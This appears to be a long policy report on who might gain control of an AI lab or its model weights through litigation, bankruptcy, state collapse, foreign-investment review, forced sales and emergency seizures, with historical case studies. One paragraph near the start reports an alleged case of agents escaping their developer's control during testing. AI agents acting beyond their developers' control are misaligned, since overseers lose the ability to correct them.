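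The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before they let the deal through. They now have to go to court if talks fail, as California did on 16 November 2026. California sued both the company and the Foundation, alleging that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit shows that an outside check exists, but California filed it four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

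### Musk's lawsuit and the time limit

Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, saying that its leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the 2025 recapitalisation. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the advisory verdict. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

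Musk immediately said that he would appeal. He first asked the judge for a separate final judgment, because his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still pending. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal article from the autumn, reports that she had not granted the request and that he had not yet filed an appeal. She had also expressed doubts about the remaining claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and had appointed a mediator. xAI has filed an appeal, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

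Time limits on lawsuits protect companies from arbitrary changes of control. Without them, someone could use an old dispute to unseat an AI developer's leaders at any time. If Musk had won everything he asked for, a judge would have removed OpenAI's chief executive at the request of a direct competitor. But a mission usually erodes through many small decisions, and a donor may not be sure that anyone has broken a promise until it is too late to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which suits slow changes better but leaves the decision to an elected politician.

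### What a stock-market listing would change

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to go ahead, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Altman has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. The company can probably afford to wait, because in November it raised $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026).

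If OpenAI listed its shares, anyone could buy them, and a bidder could make a tender offer. If the Class N stock kept its powers, someone who bought every ordinary share still couldn't appoint any directors. Issuing new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent stake and make it easier for other investors to remove directors, but it wouldn't affect the Foundation's right to name the replacements.

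Pressure on the Foundation would probably come through OpenAI's share price instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost it about 34 times its grants for the year. If the directors halted a model after OpenAI was listed, they would see that loss within minutes.

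Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI's bankers might want to weaken those powers to attract investors, and the Foundation's board could agree. Most of those voting on the change would also be directors of the company that wanted it. California's attorney general would have 21 days' notice to negotiate or ask a court to stop the change.

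## Bankruptcy of a company and collapse of a state

Shareholders' votes decide who controls a company only while it can pay its debts. Once it can't, its creditors and a bankruptcy judge have more say than its shareholders over who gets its property, which might include an AGI. A collapsing state has no court above it, so soldiers, officials and foreign governments settle who inherits its weapons. Both kinds of failure are uncommon. But the failure of a leading lab is worth planning for, because Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers about 13 times its current yearly revenue.

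### How Chapter 11 works

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a failing company keep operating while it works out what to pay its creditors. Once the company files, creditors can't sue it or seize its property, and suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because of the filing. The existing managers usually stay. They can carry on ordinary business but need the judge's permission for anything unusual, such as selling a division.

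The judge can replace the managers with a trustee for fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or if this would serve the creditors. A Justice Department official normally picks the trustee, subject to the judge's approval, so the executive branch would have some say in who ran a bankrupt AI lab. Trustees are rare in large cases, partly because boards often bring in a restructuring specialist first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, handed control to one, John Ray, hours before the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

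The company can then sell some or all of its property. It usually finds a first bidder, holds an auction and asks the judge to approve the highest or otherwise best offer. The buyer can take the property free of earlier claims, which attach to the sale proceeds instead.

Alternatively, creditors vote on a plan to reorganise the company. They often receive its new shares, while the old shareholders get little or nothing. FTX sent its creditors ballots and advertised the court hearing in The New York Times, according to the *Order Confirming Chapter 11 Plan*. People affected by a company's product can't vote on the plan unless the company owes them money.

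A bankrupt company can keep its useful contracts and drop the others. The other party to a dropped contract can claim damages but may recover only a fraction of them. Licences are better protected, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a company can't revoke a licence by dropping the contract that granted it. A customer with the right to run a lab's model on its own computers could therefore probably keep running it after someone else bought the weights.

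Promises about how a company will use its property are much weaker. The buyer may take the property free of these promises, and the people who relied on them then have at most a claim for money. The bankruptcy code makes a partial exception for personal data. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman must first advise the judge. No similar rule covers a promise about the safe use of an AI model.

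### What FTX and 23andMe sold

FTX paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in 2021 and owned about 8 per cent of the company. When FTX failed, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?* One commenter replied that the answer depended on Anthropic's governing documents and that the shares might have no votes. Newsio (2024) confirms that they had none.

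A judge approved the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares on 22 February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), after FTX reached a compromise with customers who objected. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* quotes FTX's lawyer: "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything." His job was to raise money for FTX's customers, regardless of how the sale might affect the future of AI.

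FTX sold about two-thirds of the stake in March for $884 million. The largest buyer was a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which paid $500 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*. The trading firm Jane Street paid almost $100 million. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reports that FTX sold the rest about two months later, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion, and that the largest buyer in this second sale was the venture fund G Squared.

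Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national-security grounds, but a fund owned by another Gulf monarchy became the largest buyer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's founders could reject buyers, though they took no part in the fundraising. The US government can also review foreign buyers, but a company's private veto may depend on which investors it likes.

The sale left control of Anthropic unchanged, but a similar sale today could give the buyers some votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's partners' non-voting shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If one of those partners went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its non-voting shares to unaffiliated buyers, who would generally gain the right to vote. As long as the founders' special share lasted, they would still outvote the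 buyers.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million people. Its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, resigned as chief executive so she could bid for it. The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with $256 million, but the judge let the bidding reopen, and a nonprofit Wojcicki had set up won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued to stop the company from selling anyone's data without their consent. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and hold any later owner to the same terms. The judge approved the sale in June.

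Public pressure and the ombudsman probably won customers better terms than an ordinary auction would have. But the sale also gave Wojcicki the company back without outside shareholders, which she had failed to achieve before the bankruptcy. All seven independent directors had resigned in September 2024 in a dispute over her plan to take it private. Bankruptcy can therefore entrench a founder as well as remove one. The founder of a bankrupt AI lab could likewise buy back the weights and leave the investors, and any mission trust, with the old company. People who objected to the new owner of an AGI would also have nothing to delete, unlike the nearly two million 23andMe customers who asked the company to delete their data.

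### A lab that runs out of money

Suppose an AI lab files for Chapter 11, and its main assets are its weights, computing contracts and staff. On the first day, the same managers still control its AI. But the lab needs cash to keep its data centres running, and a lender can insist on a budget and a deadline for selling the company. The lender may soon have more influence over the managers than the shareholders do.

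When a bankrupt company's model weights go to auction, bidders will want to test the model before they offer billions of dollars for it, and every test gives more people a chance to steal it or learn how to misuse it. The managers could recommend a lower bid from a more careful buyer, because the judge may approve an offer that is "otherwise best". But creditors who stood to lose money would object, and a bankruptcy judge has no particular expertise in AI safety.

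A bankrupt lab can often transfer a cheap computing contract to the buyer once someone has paid the arrears, and it can drop an expensive one. A buyer with its own data centres may want neither, so the weights and the computers could easily end up with different companies. The staff can leave, and rivals could hire most of them within weeks. The law also restricts the bonuses that a bankrupt company can pay its executives to stay. The buyer might then own a model that its competitors understood better than it did. The weights would be worth far more if the AI did most of the research itself.

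A mission trust could lose its power in either kind of bankruptcy. If someone buys only the weights, the trust keeps its rights over a company that no longer has a model. If the lab reorganises instead, the bankruptcy code requires its new charter to ban the issue of non-voting shares and to distribute votes appropriately among the classes of shares. Creditors could argue that giving one share most of the votes is not an appropriate distribution.

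### How exposed Anthropic is

Anthropic is a long way from bankruptcy, but it depends on fast growth. Its November filing shows that $451.6 billion of its commitments fall before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate of $17 billion. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue would have to rise by roughly 70 per cent from its latest rate to cover these payments alone.

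It grew far faster than that over the past year. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of the money for computing whether or not it uses the computers, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

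Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company expected about $84.6 billion more from its listing and a private share sale. Together, these funds would cover the committed payments for a little over two years without any revenue, although banks can withdraw credit when a borrower gets into trouble.

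If Anthropic did fail, its suppliers would be among its largest creditors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its commitments at about $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon, which together make up more than half of its total commitments. The suppliers' claims in court would be smaller than these sums, since they could rent the computers to someone else, but they might still have enough votes to shape a reorganisation. Google and SpaceX also develop rival models, so a bankruptcy could put Claude under the control of Anthropic's competitors.

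Suppliers could gain ownership before any bankruptcy. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the notes may turn into shares at 15 per cent below the market price. The founders' special share would still limit Broadcom's votes, but the founders might lose that share in a reorganisation.

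### Who inherited the Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four of the new states. About 1,900 strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range missiles and bombers, were in Ukraine, about 1,400 were in Kazakhstan, about 80 were in Belarus, and the rest were in Russia. There were also thousands of smaller tactical weapons, which the military had moved to Russia by May 1992.

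The Soviet president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up his when he resigned on 25 December, and it went to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president. Five days later, the leaders of the new states agreed that Yeltsin would use the weapons only with the consent of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. But those three countries had no technical means of stopping him.

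They couldn't launch the missiles on their territory either, because the codes that unlocked the weapons came from the general staff in Moscow. Ukraine took over the bases and asked the officers there to swear loyalty to it, but this didn't give it the codes. It also lacked facilities to maintain the warheads, which deteriorate. Possession still had some value, because Ukraine had factories that had built missiles and guidance systems, and some experts thought it could have gained operational control within a year or two. Russia and the United States therefore had a reason to bargain.

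Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised in May 1992 to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine held out for better terms, and in January 1994 it agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, debt relief and aid. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996, which left Russia as the only Soviet successor state with nuclear weapons.

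The United States paid for much of the clean-up after the Soviet collapse. A 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year. The resulting programme paid for safer railway wagons, secure storage and the destruction of missiles and silos. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Western governments also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that fewer of them would sell their skills to other countries. A bankrupt AI lab would need similar help to keep its researchers from scattering.

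Russia later annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine. The Budapest Memorandum offered Ukraine little beyond consultations and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Like the founders who sold their companies, Ukraine had given up its bargaining power for a promise it couldn't enforce.

Model weights can also be locked, by encrypting them so that the file is useless without the key. Good encryption may be harder to get around than the lock on a warhead, since engineers can take the warhead apart. But a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A successor state that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the decrypted weights from the machines' memory, unless the chips had special protection. It could then run the AGI without getting the key from the government in Moscow's position.

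### Courts and creditors, force and diplomacy

A bankruptcy court can choose a company's next owner because the state will enforce its orders. No court could have made Ukraine give up its warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed, so its neighbours and the United States used money, pressure and assurances. Creditors mostly care about the price, whereas governments favoured Russia partly because it already had the launch codes and partly because one nuclear successor seemed safer than four. In that respect, the Soviet succession was less arbitrary than an auction, though it depended on Russia and the United States wanting the same outcome.

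The judge approved the sale of 23andMe about three months after the company filed for bankruptcy, while the Soviet warheads took almost five years to leave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Most of the warheads sat idle in the meantime, but an AGI would probably still be in use. Every successor state with a data centre might also have a full copy, and sending one copy to an agreed heir wouldn't disarm the other states.

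### Rescue by the state

A government may decide that a company is too important to fail. In March 2009 the Obama administration made the chief executive of General Motors resign as a condition of further help. GM filed for Chapter 11 on 1 June, and 39 days later its best assets were bought by a new company, mostly owned by the US and Canadian governments and a union health trust. The US Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, having lost roughly $10 billion. The rescue kept the factories, workers and suppliers together, which an auction might not have done.

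An AI lab could be rescued for financial reasons before anyone had thought about who should hold its AGI. Suppliers have guaranteed some of the labs' debts, and a finance professor quoted by UA.News says this may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. Financial Express reports that NVIDIA has about $400 billion in obligations to other firms, and that Federal Reserve officials are watching the situation but see no immediate threat.

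Rescue is the best of the three outcomes for keeping an AGI's weights, computers and staff in one place. It also lets the government remove reckless managers. But it would give a president great influence over an AGI during a crisis, when Congress had little time to set limits. Companies that expected a rescue might also take on commitments they couldn't afford. A collapsing state couldn't rescue anyone, though a richer foreign state might pay to secure the AGI, as the United States did with the Soviet arsenal.

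Banks offer a better model than General Motors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, a federal agency took it over, gave customers access to their deposits the following Monday and sold most of the business within weeks. The largest US banks must also file plans for their failure. Congress could require a similar plan from each leading AI lab. The plan would name an interim operator, list everyone with access to the weights and require suppliers to keep the computers running for, say, 60 days. It could also require any buyer of the weights to keep the lab's safety promises. The law would need to let a judge check that the lab was insolvent. Otherwise, a president could declare a healthy company bankrupt to take its AGI.

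## Foreign investment review, forced sales and state shareholdings

The US government can forbid a foreigner to buy an American company, or order the buyer to sell it years later, if it thinks the purchase threatens national security. It could therefore block a foreign company from buying a bankrupt AI lab, even if that company made the highest bid and the bankruptcy judge approved the sale. Many other governments have similar powers. These powers let a government influence who holds an AGI without owning or running the company that built it.

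### How a CFIUS case proceeds

In the United States, these cases go to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices are full members. The buyer and the target usually file together. Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires a filing for certain purchases, including some that involve critical technology.

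For a simple deal, the companies can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. Otherwise they file a full notice, and CFIUS has 45 days to review it and up to 45 more to investigate. It may then clear the deal, agree on conditions with the companies, or refer the case to the president. Conditions might keep sensitive data in the country or bar the foreign owner from certain sites. The president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision.

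Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government normally can't reopen it unless the companies misled officials or broke the conditions. A buyer who never files has no such protection. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that the power to call in a deal never expires.

CFIUS handled 347 transactions in 2025, including 207 full notices. It investigated 114 of those notices and imposed or agreed conditions in 15 before clearing them. Companies withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 and abandoned ten of the deals. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025. Refiling restarts the clock, so a difficult case can take longer than the legal deadlines for a single filing.

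Presidents made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed between 2016 and 2025, about one in 250. That count understates the committee's influence, because companies that expect a refusal tend to withdraw first. But CFIUS cleared most deals without conditions, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Courts can do little when the government refuses to allow a foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell four wind-farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* that the government had taken its property without due process. The government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply. But the judges did not review whether the wind farms were dangerous, because the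 law leaves that judgment to the president. A foreign owner of an AI lab could probably insist on a hearing, but not on a court's review of whether its ownership was dangerous.

### A hostile bid that ended at the White House

In early 2018, Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, was trying to buy its American rival Qualcomm for about $117 billion. Qualcomm's board refused, so Broadcom nominated six candidates for the 11 board seats. Two days before the shareholders were due to vote, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting. A week later, President Trump prohibited the takeover and disqualified all of Broadcom's candidates.

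CFIUS feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let the Chinese company Huawei take the lead in 5G, so it was partly judging how well Broadcom would run the company. A review of a bid for an AI lab could similarly depend on how much the bidder would spend on safety, which is a good question to ask. But Qualcomm's board had asked CFIUS to review the bid. Directors who want to keep their jobs have an interest in finding a security problem, and here the president's order also disqualified the candidates running against them.

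Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States and completed the move about three weeks after the order. If it had moved a few months earlier, CFIUS might have had no power over the bid.

### TikTok: one law and five delays

The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 without seeking CFIUS review, and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, but neither he nor President Biden enforced the order.

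Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that would bar app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok starting on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. To lift the ban, the president had to find that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the American app and that the app had no "operational relationship" with ByteDance. The law specifically ruled out cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see.

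TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. A federal appeals court rejected this in December 2024, writing that the government had acted "solely to protect that freedom from a foreign adversary nation" (Fortune, 2024). In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided on 17 January, the U.S. Supreme Court also found no violation. The vote was 9–0, and Biden's officials, with three days left in office, said they wouldn't enforce the law (Techdirt, *SCOTUS*, 2025).

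Trump took office the day after the ban began and told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, if there was evidence of significant progress towards a sale. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* counts five, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. The last came in the White House's executive order of 25 September 2025, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), which also approved a sale in advance. The order required the attorney general to assure app stores and hosting companies in writing that they had broken no law. It also changed the 2020 order so that an agreement between CFIUS and some of the new investors would be enough to end that earlier order.

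### What the new owners bought

The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each own 15 per cent of the new joint venture. According to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025), ByteDance would keep 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit of 20 per cent, and affiliates of its existing investors would get 30.1 per cent. Smaller investors, including Michael Dell's family office, own the rest.

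Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes how responsibility for TikTok's American operations is divided. The joint venture decides which videos to remove and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Oracle stores the data and helps check the source code. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and online shopping. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of the joint venture's seven directors, and the joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, previously worked at TikTok.

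Two people with shares in Google's and Facebook's parent companies are suing to have the deal declared unlawful. They say that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). In April they asked to add claims from a former TikTok employee (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, 2026). The Justice Department replied that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in June (*Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, 2026). If the department wins on either point, the court may never decide whether the sale met the law's test.

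TikTok's separation from ByteDance in the United States seems incomplete. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarises an October investigation by Politico, which found that American staff still worked with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging software. The investigation found no proof that Chinese officials were steering what Americans watched or reading their data.

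The same weakness would matter more in a forced sale of an AI lab. A buyer who received a licence and a copy of the weights, but relied on the old owner to train the next model, would have little beyond the current model. A law requiring the sale would also need to transfer the people and methods behind the lab's next model.

### Did a change of president make the outcome capricious?

Congress had given a security reason for the sale, and the Supreme Court had accepted that reason, so the sale itself wasn't capricious. ByteDance eventually gave up most of its American business.

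The timing and the terms are harder to defend. A law that both parties had supported went unenforced for a year because Trump had changed his mind. He had tried to ban TikTok in his first term and promised to "save" it in the 2024 campaign, so the reversal did not come from the change of presidents, though voters knew about it before they elected him. People usually recommend a statute with fixed dates and a narrow extension to prevent capricious control, but it didn't work here because nobody could make the president enforce it. A year's delay in removing a dangerous owner of an AGI could cover several generations of models.

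Investors also agreed to pay the government a fee of about $10 billion for the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Woodhouse (2026) in *US slated to receive $10 billion fee from investors for TikTok deal*. They paid about $2.5 billion of this at closing, according to Newsmax's *Trump Admin to Get $10 Billion Fee From TikTok Deal* (2026). Vice-President Vance had valued the whole American business at about $14 billion. Fees this large give a government a reason to force sales that security doesn't require, and to prefer the buyer who pays it most.

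US Steel is a clearer case of a new president reversing his predecessor's decision. In January 2025 Biden blocked its $14.9 billion sale to Nippon Steel on security grounds. Trump had also opposed the sale as a candidate, but he ordered a new review and allowed the sale in June. The two presidents weren't judging quite the same deal, because Nippon had promised more investment and given the government a special share, but the threat from Japan hadn't changed since January.

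### Nexperia and Manus

In 2025 the Dutch government tried to control decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, without changing its owner. On 30 September it used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to stop Nexperia from moving assets or replacing managers without the government's permission. The minister feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe.

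Nexperia's European executives went to court the next day. The judges suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, over doubts about his management and conflicts of interest. They also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer vote those shares. Court papers later showed that American officials had warned the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to be removed for Nexperia to escape US export restrictions. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

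China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force. The judges ordered a full investigation in February 2026 and added further measures in November. Although the Dutch had removed a chief executive they distrusted, they lost control of much of the company's production because the Chinese unit ignored headquarters.

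China has used similar powers to block a foreign takeover of a company that had moved abroad. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. It moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology. In March officials reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

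Manus was legally a Singapore company and its buyer, Meta, was American, so Chinese officials had few direct means of enforcing the order on either. But they had power over founders who were in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A developer therefore can't necessarily escape a government by changing its registered address. Governments have good reason to review such deals before they close, because they can't fully reverse a purchase once the engineers have explained their work to the buyer.

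### Shares as leverage

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, resign immediately because of his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of its shares, and Tan kept his job. The government paid mostly with grants it had already promised Intel, as Reason notes. Tan probably did not negotiate freely, though Intel badly needed both money and goodwill.

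The stake had grown from $10 billion to about $50 billion by June 2026, according to Reuters, and Trump told Fortune magazine that he should have asked for more. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. This keeps officials out of daily decisions, but it also protects the directors. If a tenth of the votes always go to the board, a challenger needs more than 55 per cent of the remaining votes to win.

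A golden share carries little or no claim on profits but lets its owner veto certain decisions. At US Steel, the government can block the company from moving its headquarters, shifting production abroad or cutting promised investment. The company's charter gives these vetoes to Trump or his nominee while he is president and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments, through which the next president will inherit them. A golden share in an AI lab could let a government block the sale of the weights or a change to the model's rules. Such a veto would suit an AGI better than a claim on profits, but the share's terms would have to specify who could use the veto after a handover and for what purposes.

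The idea of government stakes in AI companies came partly from the companies. Sam Altman first raised it with Trump in 2025, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. OpenAI later discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and suggested that other leading companies do the same, according to Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*. That was far less than Senator Sanders's 50 per cent. The money would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a share of the state's oil wealth. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported in June 2026 that the treasury secretary wanted to use the shares to start savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Most of the industry disliked the idea, and any such plan would probably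 need a vote in Congress.

At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $62 billion but would give the government no say over the directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints. The greater danger is that the government and the company would go easy on each other. Anthropic held no talks about a stake and faced the June export controls, while OpenAI, which was offering shares, received only a request. Other companies could reasonably suspect that the offer led to gentler treatment, although the difference doesn't prove it, since Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was older and the government also cited a specific security flaw.

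### Security or friendly owners

The security case for these powers is strong for AGI. A hostile government that bought a lab could copy the weights on the first day, and no later court order would get them back. Officials can also enforce conditions on a buyer after the founders have left. Reviewing one sale interferes with private owners much less than nationalisation would.

Critics answer that the power to reject buyers also lets officials choose the buyer. The TikTok plaintiffs say the deal "rewarded allies". They point to Trump's friendship with Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, to donations from leaders of two other investors, Susquehanna and General Atlantic, and to MGX's purchase of $2 billion of a cryptocurrency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. The plaintiffs own shares in TikTok's competitors, so they have an interest of their own. Susquehanna and General Atlantic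 had also backed ByteDance for years, which is a more ordinary explanation for their place in the deal, and Oracle was already storing TikTok's American data. But there was no open auction, so outsiders can't tell whether a buyer without such ties could have won.

Kalash suggests limits for government shareholdings. The shares would belong to a fund separate from the department that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the company would get no protection from competition law, liability or bankruptcy. These rules would remove most of the leverage that comes from ownership, but a president could still put pressure on a lab through export controls and defence contracts.

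Congress could let judges with security clearances examine the president's reasons in reviews of sales, as well as the procedure. It could also ban fees, and require an auction whenever the government forces a sale. These changes would not cover American buyers, because CFIUS reviews only foreign ones. An American billionaire could buy a leading lab without any security review, even if he planned to dismiss its safety staff immediately. Congress could extend the review to every buyer, but the president could then block anyone from buying control of an AI company.

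## Emergency seizure of private companies and its legal limits

In an emergency, a US president might want to seize an AI lab, as earlier presidents seized railways, mines and factories. Most of them could cite a law that allowed the seizure and limited how long it could last. A president who seized an AI company today would have much less legal authority, but might still control the company for weeks or months before a court ended the seizure.

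### Railways and factories under wartime laws

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when freight was piling up on the way to the Atlantic ports. A 1916 law let him run transport systems in wartime. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the competing lines as one network, but the shareholders still owned them. In March 1918 Congress promised the owners a yearly rent based on their recent average income. It also required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty's ratification. The owners got them back on 1 March 1920, nearly 16 months after the fighting ended.

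In the Second World War, most seizures arose from labour disputes. A law of June 1943 let the president take over a plant if a dispute threatened war production, and required its return within 60 days after production recovered. The managers and workers usually stayed, while officials imposed the terms of a settlement. The government had to pay for damage it caused. After the government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine and imposed a wage rise, the Supreme Court held that it owed the company the cost of that rise.

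Some managers resisted seizure. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office. The army took over more of the company's stores that December. A judge ruled a month later that the law didn't cover shops, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in June 1945. The government returned the business in October, before the Supreme Court could rule on the case.

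Justice Felix Frankfurter noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that Congress had passed at least 16 laws since 1916 that allowed seizures. Each law set limits, such as a time limit, a defined emergency or a requirement to negotiate with the owner first. Frankfurter found only three earlier seizures that took place without a law authorizing them or a declared war, all in the second half of 1941.

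### Truman and the steel mills

During the Korean War, American steelworkers called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and later wrote that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

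In 1947, Congress considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants during strikes. The Defense Production Act allowed Truman to requisition property, but his lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". He relied instead on his general constitutional powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief.

On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to return the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June. The vote was six to three, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote that taking property to settle labour disputes was a job for Congress. The dissenters objected that the ruling left a president powerless when only a president could act in time.

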